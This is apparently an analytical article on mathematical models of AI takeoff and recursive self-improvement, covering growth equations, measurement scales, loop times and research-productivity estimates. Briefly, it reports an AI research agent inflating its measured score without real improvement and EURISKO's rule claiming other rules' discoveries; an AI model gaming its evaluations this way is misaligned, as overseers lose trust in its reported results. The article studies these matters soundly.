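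*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the talk, gives their answer. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine anyone can afford. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, and the explosion can go only as fast as people add hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough. When the missing insight comes, this "hardware overhang" will let people run very many copies at once. They could also use the surplus to run the AI faster, the use Salamon (2011) stressed. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

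Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies that a long wait for the right ideas makes the takeoff sharper. This is a problem for people who dismiss takeoff models because human-level AI is far off, since the usual reason for thinking it far off is that nobody has the right ideas. Brooks's guess of 300 years rests on a reason of this kind. If computing power per dollar doubled every ten years until then, the eventual discoverers would have about a billion times as much per dollar as people have now. But Brooks thinks researchers are working with the wrong kind of stuff, and if human-level AI needs something other than digital computers, centuries of improvement in digital computers may not help. The doubling could also stop well before then, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do.

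Other modellers find that a later arrival goes with a slower takeoff. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by economic value, an earlier starting point than Solomonoff's. The median simulation takes about three years to get from there to 100%. The report assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI that could automate all of these tasks, even with 2020 algorithms. In this framework, a late arrival means that the required amount is very large, so the gap between 20% and 100% can be large too. Companies will also be using much of the world's supply of chips for their biggest training runs by the time AI reaches 20%, which leaves them less room to speed up by using more.

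AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both arrival and takeoff, and it too links early arrival with fast takeoff. In 17% of all its simulations, improvements in the AI's research judgement would by themselves make each doubling of research speed take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share is 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. This is partly because the same parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and partly because the modellers built in a correlation between progress in coding and progress in research judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubted the result. He suspected that takeoff after a long wait would be extremely fast because of the computing power that "will have piled up by then".

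These results differ because the modellers assume different reasons for the wait. The wait makes takeoff sharper if hardware improves while people look for a missing idea, but not if they are waiting for enough hardware. As evidence that an idea was missing, Shulman and Sandberg noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence, although better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing. Experience since then fits the hardware explanation better, and AI Futures Project judges that forecasts based on the computing power of the brain have a surprisingly good record. But a shortage of hardware can't easily explain a wait of centuries. At one doubling every ten years, hardware would improve a millionfold in two centuries, so anyone who attributes such a wait to hardware must also expect the improvement to slow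 down greatly or stop.

Shulman and Sandberg's soft case is also probably less soft than they thought. They assumed that a project that built the first human-level AI could not run many copies of it. But training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the hardware used for training can run many copies at once, however early the AI arrives.

Their argument also matters to people who think human-level AI is a long way off. A breakthrough after many decades of disappointment would catch most institutions unprepared. Sandberg considered keeping safeguards against it, deliberately slowing hardware improvement, and working harder on human brain simulation in the hope of an earlier and gentler transition. He doubted that anyone would maintain expensive protection against something that seemed unlikely, or want to slow hardware down. But those are decisions for the decades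 before human-level AI arrives, and they depend on how takeoff would go afterwards.

### Where "centuries away" comes from

So far we have assumed that human-level AI is centuries away. But a forecast of several centuries requires a rate of progress and an assumption about how that rate will change, so it comes from a growth model, even if nobody wrote the model down.

Suppose everyone agrees that capability is now growing by 5% a year and must rise 1,000-fold to reach human level. Under the power law, the time this takes still varies greatly with r.

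| r | Years to human level | Yearly growth rate on arrival | Years for the next 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,225 | 0.16% | about 38,700 |
| 1 | 138 | 5% | 138 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 158% | 1.2 |

Three people who agree on today's capability, today's growth rate and how much further capability must rise can therefore disagree about the date by more than a thousand years. Someone who objects to takeoff models because the date is so distant has already assumed something about r, the quantity those models are about.

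The last column shows that a person who expects a long wait because r is low should also expect a slow takeoff, provided r stays the same. But r may change when machines take over the research. In Jones's equation, it jumps from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, or from 0.5 to 1.5 if β = 0.5 and λ = 1. Even with the higher r, if the machines at first did only as much research as the people they replaced, progress would start from 0.16% a year, and the equation would take another 1,265 years to reach infinity. With a machine workforce 1,000 times as large, it would take 15 months. After a very long wait, the speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much computing power has accumulated.

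Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries came from an even simpler growth model. The experts he asked typically said that their subfields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years, and he extended that absolute pace, which is the case r = 0. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* records that he asked about 15 people. Of the nine whose views on the rate of progress are known, four said it was speeding up, three said it was steady, as Hanson's estimate assumes, and two said it was slowing down. If a field went from nothing to 5% in the last twenty years, the remaining 95% takes 380 years at a steady pace, but only about 66 if the pace doubles every twenty years. Nine informal answers can't settle which pace is right.

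Forecasts of the near future are sensitive in the same way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. METR considered the model too sensitive to it and built one with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kokotajlo found that, with his own settings for the AI Futures Model, assuming plain exponential growth moved the forecast for automated coding five years later, to 2034.

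### Hanson's complaint about weak claims

A model that holds for any arrival date may hold because it has very little content. Hanson made this complaint about Chalmers's argument, replying that if "within centuries" is good enough, we can reach the conclusion just by assuming that ordinary history continues, without discussing machines that design machines.

Hanson pointed to three eras of growth. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years among foragers and about every thousand years among farmers, and the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century. If a new era speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every few months. If the eras contain similar numbers of doublings, that change should come within a century or so. Measured IQ has also been rising by about three points a decade in rich countries. Civilisation as a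 whole can do many mental tasks far better than it could a hundred thousand years ago, and Hanson thought this total capacity was what mattered for curing diseases or ending poverty. He therefore thought the default future would meet Chalmers's description of superintelligence anyway.

This is largely right as a criticism of the first premise. Predicting far more capable minds within centuries adds little to what a long-run growth chart would suggest. But the growth trend is weak evidence too, since it contains only two past jumps in the growth rate, and the steady rise in IQ scores would add only 90 points in three hundred years. The trend also leaves out what Chalmers's second and third premises are about. Doubling every few months might result from a single laboratory automating its own research or from millions of firms gradually buying better machines, and people would prepare for these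 differently.

Hanson's complaint is a reason to use equations instead of vague words. Solomonoff's claim that a certain budget leads to hundredfold growth in 11 years is much stronger than "soon after", and so is the claim that software progress explodes if λ exceeds β. Both claims are worth stating because they could turn out to be wrong. Sandberg similarly valued growth models in general because they force people to state their assumptions. He thought their predictions might matter less than showing how different assumptions change the result.

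### Whether early research goes stale

Hanson also thought that most work on the dangers of AI was premature. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He believed that people who anticipate problems usefully tend to work from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions of systems. He also expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late. He thought it was too early even to build up a research field.

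*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay Ord published in July 2014, explains when such a worry is justified. The main problem, which Ord called *nearsightedness*, is that a person who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that some other danger mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Someone who starts later has better information and tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

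Some kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord listed finding out which direction to go in, acquiring lasting skills or influence, and increasing the number of people who will work on the problem later. He thought that doing these early could plausibly make an hour's work ten times as valuable. Two ways of spending the same hour could then differ a hundredfold in value. He also considered *serial depth*, meaning that some research has stages that people must finish in order. This favours an early start, but he was least sure about it, because the business examples he knew covered only a couple of years.

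Ord had in mind a wait of 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of experts at the time. Nearsightedness would be far worse over three centuries. A movement founded today might not last long enough for its growth to matter, and a specialist in today's AI systems would be training to work on systems that nobody will be using by then. Hanson's case against detailed technical work is therefore strong if his timeline is right. His confidence that there will be clear warnings is less justified, because a breakthrough after a long wait for a missing idea might come with few warnings.

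Toy models are less prone to nearsightedness than most research because they contain so little about the present. Solomonoff's essay discusses expert systems and hardware prices that are now only of historical interest. Soon after finishing it, he decided that his price for brain-sized hardware might have been 3 to 10 times too low, and that he had overestimated the machine capacity needed to match the computer science community by at least as much. Both corrections affect R, or the date at which R reaches a given value. The equation for C does not change, so a reader can still put in new numbers. Such a model also takes little work to make, and its main use is to help people decide which questions deserve years of work, which Ord wanted done early.

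Few people need to choose a single date before deciding any of this. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than a century. He argues that in the slower cases people should rely less on the details of today's companies, governments and technology, and that founding research fields and doing foundational research become more valuable. A book started now would take about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives before then, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value.

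## Using the model to think about intelligence and self-improvement

Anyone who writes down dA/dt = kA^r has to decide what A measures, while people who say only that intelligence will "explode" can postpone that decision. The choice may change the shape of the curve. In Roth's model with a = 1/2, accumulated research grows quadratically (r = 1/2) while intelligence grows linearly (r = 0). Both describe the same machine over the same period, so whether its progress is speeding up depends on the measure.

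One reader replied that Roth's analysis meant little, because if a measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the logarithm is also a measure of intelligence.

Ord shows that chess ratings have this problem in practice. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Some papers have contrasted the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, but "exponential" would have been just as accurate.

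### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either of them grows without limit, the other does too. If one measure has singular growth, any measure similar to it does too. For example, any measure is similar to its own logarithm. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The logarithm of A grows much more slowly and is only 6.9 when A reaches 1,000, but it also becomes infinite at t = 1. Research and intelligence are similar in Roth's model. Their exponents are a and 2 − 1/a, and one is above 1 exactly when the other is.

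Similar measures can disagree about weaker claims, such as whether growth is "faster than exponential", because the answer depends partly on the scale. For example, the curve e^(0.05t²) eventually outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm is a parabola, which grows more slowly than an exponential.

The result of testing whether r is above 1 can also depend on the scale used to measure A. If dA/dt = A^1.5, A becomes infinite in finite time. The same process in terms of B = log A is dB/dt = e^(B/2), which isn't a power law. Someone who fitted a power law to it while B was below 2 would find an exponent below 1, and might report diminishing returns even though growth is heading for a singularity.

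Some pairs of measures are not similar, and switching between them can make even a singularity disappear. Ord's example is the average time a system works between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and steady work lowers that rate by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks failed | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
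| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | none | infinite |

The last column follows dA/dt = A²/100 exactly, so its growth is singular with r = 2. But all that happens in month 10 is that reliability reaches 100%, which is not paradoxical. Ord compares this with the equations for a black hole, which at first seemed to become infinite at its edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

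*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives a similar example. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, its intelligence reaches infinity at perfect play. Hutter thought the original scale more sensible because a gain of 0.001 makes a program only slightly better, wherever it started.

Hutter also favours a bounded scale for intelligence in general. It measures the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, averaged over all of them with more weight on the simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, scores highest. No singularity is possible on such a scale, but this tells us little about takeoff. People may score so low that machines could still climb far beyond them, or a tiny lead near the top may decide who wins, as a split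 second does in a race. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top, though he can't rule it out.

One way to avoid the problem is to ask about particular achievements. The date a program first beats the world champion is the same whether we measure its skill in Elo or in odds. Solomonoff also forecast something people could count, the size of the computer science community.

### METR's time horizon

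The best-known measure of general AI capability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert takes on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, with both its original estimates and a partly updated set. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis, put the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

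A time horizon is something like an average time between failures. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. It then has an even chance of finishing a 69-hour task. With a 0.5% chance, the figure is 138 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so progress that appears as exponential growth on a graph of horizons would appear as a curve flattening out towards zero on a graph of error rates.

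If the error rate reached zero, the horizon would be infinite. Ord points out that this would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or thinking creatively, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. An infinite horizon also wouldn't speed up the self-improvement loop, because the horizon measures how long a task the agent can complete, not how quickly it works.

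The horizon is therefore a poor choice for A in a model of an intelligence explosion, but it may be a good way to forecast when AI will manage a project of a given length. Those forecasts depend on whether the doublings are getting shorter. The AI Futures Model uses horizons to predict when coding will be automated, which is why it is so sensitive to the parameter that controls how the doubling time changes.

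The data are least reliable for long tasks, where they would be most informative. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in task lengths could cut the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though anything from no cut to a 60% cut remains possible. A 30% cut is only about half a doubling, so it hardly affects a trend over six years. But the errors especially inflate the horizons of the most capable models, which could make growth look faster than exponential when it isn't. The longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and according to Ord, METR warns against using the current test to estimate horizons beyond that.

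### Faster and smarter

Hutter also asks whether a faster machine is a more intelligent one. If a machine and its surroundings both run twice as fast, only someone with an outside clock could tell. If only the machine speeds up, it can think for longer about each thing it observes. Its decisions will probably be better reasoned, but it will have no more information than before, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from limited information.

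How much speed helps depends on the problem. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to find, so more speed adds nothing. A perfect strategy exists in chess too, but finding it by search would take far more computing power than anyone has, so extra speed keeps improving play. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a sceptical argument about speed from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who says that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

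This distinction affects what takeoff models can show. Solomonoff's model and the one built on Jones's equation both describe a labour explosion. Even with unlimited labour of human quality, we might not have what Chalmers called AI++. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of system good at everything, because much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Performance may level off on problems where no such check exists.

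Walsh's example of a sped-up dog is a weaker objection to takeoff than it first appears, because people can do research and dogs can't, however fast they think. A research team that thinks and works a hundred times as fast gets through a century of work in a year, and some of that work may produce better ways of thinking. Ord also notes that a constant speed-up, without acceleration, could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, and institutions would have to keep up. The dog example does show that the starting point matters, because running a system faster doesn't help with a necessary research step that it can't do.

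### How long one loop takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, self-improvement is continuous, and every tiny gain immediately starts to produce further gains. In reality, someone or something has to design a change, build it and test it before the improved system can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, a term he took from the study of populations and epidemics.

A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker also produces feedback in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume jumps at that interval. The jumps are close enough together that people hear a continuous rise, and a smooth equation describes it well enough. In AI development a loop may take months or years, and then the model has to include the steps.

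The smooth equation dA/dt = A² takes A from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in loops that each take one unit of time and add A² to A at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite at any given time. The same is true of any rule that adds a finite amount per loop, as long as the loops never get shorter than some fixed time.

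Ord turned this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be the lengths of successive loops. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold.

- The loop lengths add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains in A add up to more than any finite amount.

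If either condition fails, the other can't make up for it. If the nth loop takes 1/n units of time, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so growth isn't singular even if each loop multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 units, all the loops together take about 100.6 units, and growth is singular even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to A.

The second process, which has the singularity, nevertheless grows far less than the first for nearly all of its course. In the first, with A starting at 1, A has more than 600 digits after four loops, at t = 2.1. In the second, A has increased by only about 461 one unit of time before it becomes infinite, even after some 10^200 loops. The theorem describes what the equations imply if they hold forever. Predicting how far capability will rise in the next five years requires the actual sizes of the gains and lengths of the loops.

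The second condition fails when returns are poor enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which a system puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back only the logarithm of w. With w = 1,000, the gain is about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it, so shorter loops wouldn't help such a system.

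Alexander's simulated Einstein shows how a minimum loop time changes an explosion. It starts with 40 breakthroughs a year, or one every 9.1 days. If each breakthrough makes the next one come 10% faster, each wait is 1/1.1 times the one before, and all the waits add up to about 100 days. (The 90 days given earlier came from shortening each wait by a tenth, which is a slightly stronger assumption.) Now suppose a breakthrough always takes at least a day, perhaps because the machine has to run tests. The waits shrink as before until about day 90, when they reach one day. From then on, capability grows by 10% a day.

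There is no singularity, but by the end of the year there have been 298 breakthroughs, and capability is about two trillion times its starting value. If the minimum test length is a week instead of a day, the limit takes effect in late January, and capability ends the year at about 130 times its starting value. Making the minimum test seven times longer therefore reduces the year's growth in this model from incomprehensible to disruptive.

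Ord thinks that some minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades and training a new model takes months, while an agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the program around a language model that supplies its tools and instructions, in seconds. But a loop that takes seconds changes only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. He therefore expects an explosion to have several phases:

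1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI shortens the loop, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The loop can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence if silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data reach their own limits first. Based on this analysis, Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which they could do now.

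Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor shows how much generation time matters. As Yudkowsky recounts, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. Doubling at that rate takes about 1,150 generations, which lasted two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of short-lived fragments. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and pulled out the control rod in small steps. Yudkowsky's point is that the return on each loop and the length of the loop are separate facts, and that it is safer to understand both beforehand. He doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium.

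### When the system gets harder to improve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses different terms for the same problem in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a series of notes on the book, he equates the rate of change in intelligence with *optimization power* (the effort people or machines put into improving the system) divided by *recalcitrance* (how hard the system is to improve).

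Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote out the equation to criticise it. Suppose optimization power is αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is what outsiders contribute (unrelated to Jones's β). If recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = (αI + β)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance may rise, because a system will find the easy improvements first. If it rises linearly with intelligence, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and dI/dt approaches a constant. Intelligence then grows linearly, so there is no intelligence explosion.

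His algebra is right, and he is right that rising optimization power doesn't guarantee an explosion. But his example assumes that gains get harder very quickly. In the model built on Jones's equation with λ = 1, it corresponds to a fishing-out effect of 2, so each doubling of capability makes the next 1% gain four times as hard.

Recalcitrance also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units. Suppose the fishing-out effect is 0.5. When A doubles, the next 1% gain takes 41% more work. But 1% of A is now twice as large, so a gain of one unit takes 29% less work than before. Recalcitrance has risen if gains are measured in percentages but fallen if they are measured in units, so people may disagree about whether it rises even if they agree on all the facts.

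Benthall's second argument was about prediction, which he took to be an essential part of intelligence. He considered an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs and updates them on data, and listed four ways it might predict better.

- It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better initial beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them except by using data.
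- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concluded that a system can't improve its predictions much by rewriting itself, and that governments should worry more about access to data and storage. The first two limits are real, but he doesn't say how far away they are. If software could become a million times as efficient before it reached them, they wouldn't prevent a takeoff. The need for data is a stronger point. A cleverer experimenter can't speed up a physical process that takes a month, so data collection could set a minimum generation time in some fields. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

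*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines these ideas in one model, which includes the human researchers who work with the AI. It has three main quantities: how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how long an improvement takes to make research more productive. The last two are close to recalcitrance and generation time. A laboratory can study all three even if it is nowhere near human-level AI.

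### Loops that already exist

For decades, people have been building systems that improve themselves. None of these systems needed human-level AI, so even someone who thinks human-level AI will never exist can apply the model to them.

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often use a compiler to compile its own code. Suppose a programmer changes a compiler so that it produces faster programs, then runs it on its own code. The result is a faster compiler. If she compiles the same code again with the new compiler, it produces an exact copy of itself. Developers of the widely used compiler GCC use this as a test, checking that the second and third rounds give identical results.

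This loop stops after one gain, because speeding up a compiler doesn't give it new ways to make programs faster. The total gain in the theorem is therefore finite. The machine's output improves, but its ability to design, which matters for Good's argument, doesn't. Calling it "self-improving" is accurate but has no bearing on whether an explosion would happen.

EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for changing other rules. In 1981 and 1982, Lenat used it to design fleets that won a national tournament of a space-battle game, though he also sorted through its ideas and claimed part of the credit. One rule got a high rating by attaching its own name to other rules' discoveries. EURISKO could change how it improved itself, but its gains did not keep compounding, and Lenat moved on to a project to give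 computers common-sense knowledge.

Systems built on language models have repeated this pattern. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. When a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, for example, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often get worse. They distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at tasks by a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. They think no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. The mathematician John von Neumann thought there was a threshold for machines that build machines, below which each machine makes a simpler one and above which the process "can become explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that AI has a similar threshold.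 They propose that it is a system's ability to model its own workings, but this is still a hypothesis.

The clearest gains have come from coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several, including the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which went from solving 17% to 53% of a sample of software problems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, a system that keeps an archive of agents. In each round, the system picks an agent to analyse its own failures and rewrite its own code, and adds the new version to the archive if that version can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. By then it had better editing tools, for example, and would make several attempts at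 a problem and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The comparison suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements, which is the feedback that Good's argument depends on. But it doesn't show that progress accelerated. The run took about two weeks, and the underlying language model never changed. When the researchers put a newer model inside the best agent, it solved 59.5% of the problems, whereas the first agent solved only 19% with the same model. The researchers also kept the procedure for choosing which agents to develop fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that it can also edit the mechanism of improvement.

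*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a usable criterion for compounding. A system shows *recursive gain* if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue along a whole sequence of systems. A rising score isn't enough, and neither is faster progress over calendar time, which might come from extra computers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that bigger gains in one generation needn't make the next generation any shorter, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time.

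The company Weco AI has come closest to testing this. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI research agent propose 99 rewrites of another agent's code over eight days. They kept a rewrite only if it raised the agent's grade on data that the agent couldn't see. Seven rewrites passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four tests that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. In two other runs, two and four rewrites passed.

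The hidden data were partly meant to guard against the kind of trick that EURISKO's rule used. On a separate set of programming tasks, the agent raised its measured score without a matching real improvement in 32% of cases, down from 55%.

The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the first two took six proposals and the other five took 79. This lack of acceleration isn't evidence against compounding, because the human-built agent, not the improved ones, made every proposal. As in Jones's equation with a fixed number of researchers, progress should slow as the easy ideas run out.

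Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an *ignition test*. They put the best agent from the first half of the run in charge of proposing rewrites and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. If that difference is real, it is a recursive gain, because the new agent did similar work in half the steps. But the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much. Even a clear success would have covered only one turn of the loop, and the criterion requires several.

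Loops that improve the training of the model are slower. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. The agent benefits only when a later Gemini model replaces the one inside it. Suppose that this loop takes six months and that each turn shortens the next by another 1%. The loop lengths then add up to 50 years, so the process would formally be an explosion, provided the total gain in capability is unlimited. But the loop would take 25 years to shorten to three months. By the theorem, this process belongs to the same class as Alexander's Einstein, so to know whether such a loop matters, one has to measure how large the later gains are and how short the loop can get.

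## Using the model to think about research productivity

In r = 1 + λ − β, the stepping-on-toes effect λ and the fishing-out effect β both describe ordinary human research, whether in chip design, crop breeding or AI. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2400 can therefore estimate them today and learn something about research productivity.

The measurement is simpler than the equation suggests. In Jones's equation, technology grows at a percentage rate of δL^λ/A^β. If a technology has grown at a steady rate for decades, the top and bottom of that fraction must have been rising equally fast. It follows that

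λ/β = (growth rate of the technology) / (growth rate of research effort).

This ratio is the *returns to research*, the number of times a technology doubles each time research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson call it r, and like the returns exponent, it has a threshold of 1. Suppose the efficiency of some kind of software doubles every 10 months while the number of people working on it doubles every 14 months. The returns to research are then 1.4. If the software took over the research, and the research workforce grew in proportion to the software's efficiency, growth would be singular.

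Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) recommend this method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but warn that it works only while growth is roughly steady. A real intelligence explosion would break that condition.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known measurements of research productivity are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For each of several fields, they divided the growth rate of some output by the number of researchers behind it, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked, including in farming and medicine. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers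 as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s without any lasting increase in growth, and research productivity halved about every 13 years.

Falling research productivity isn't enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, because β also depends on how much the technology improved in the meantime. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while the chips improved by about 35% a year, so β is about 0.2 if λ = 1. In the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology, measured by how much the country produces from given labour and capital, improved by less than 2%, so β is about 3. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings in chips, which is far above the threshold, but only a third of a doubling in the wider economy, which is far below it.

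The same numbers are useful to someone with no interest in AI. With λ = 1, the equation implies that if the number of researchers stopped growing, a technology's growth rate would halve after 1/(βg) years, where g is today's rate. That is about 15 years for chips and 20 for the economy. Over those periods, chips would improve 32-fold, while the economy's technology would improve by 25%. A government deciding whether to keep expanding its research workforce has to make a calculation like this.

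These figures depend on the choice of scale. If we measured chips by the number of transistors along one edge, which is the square root of the number on the whole chip, the growth rate and the returns to research would both halve. We have less choice of scale in a self-improvement loop, because A has to measure how much research the technology can do. We could use the figure of 5 to predict what would happen if chips designed chips only if twice as many transistors could do twice as much design work. Software efficiency is a better measure in this respect, because doubling it doubles the automated workforce.

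### Returns to research in software

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting everyone who had published a paper touching on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of the returns to research was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also studied four fields less related to current AI, and its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

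Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated returns for algorithms of every kind. The median type improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives returns of about 4. They advise being especially cautious about this figure.

Their overall guess for AI software is 1 to 4. This is higher than most of the measurements because they add two things that the measurements mostly leave out: improvements made after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools, and new abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether. They think each could double the returns, which is plausible but is a judgement rather than a measurement. This matters because several of the unadjusted figures are close to 1.

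*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast an explosion would be. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39 and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the present pace, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's after 17 months.

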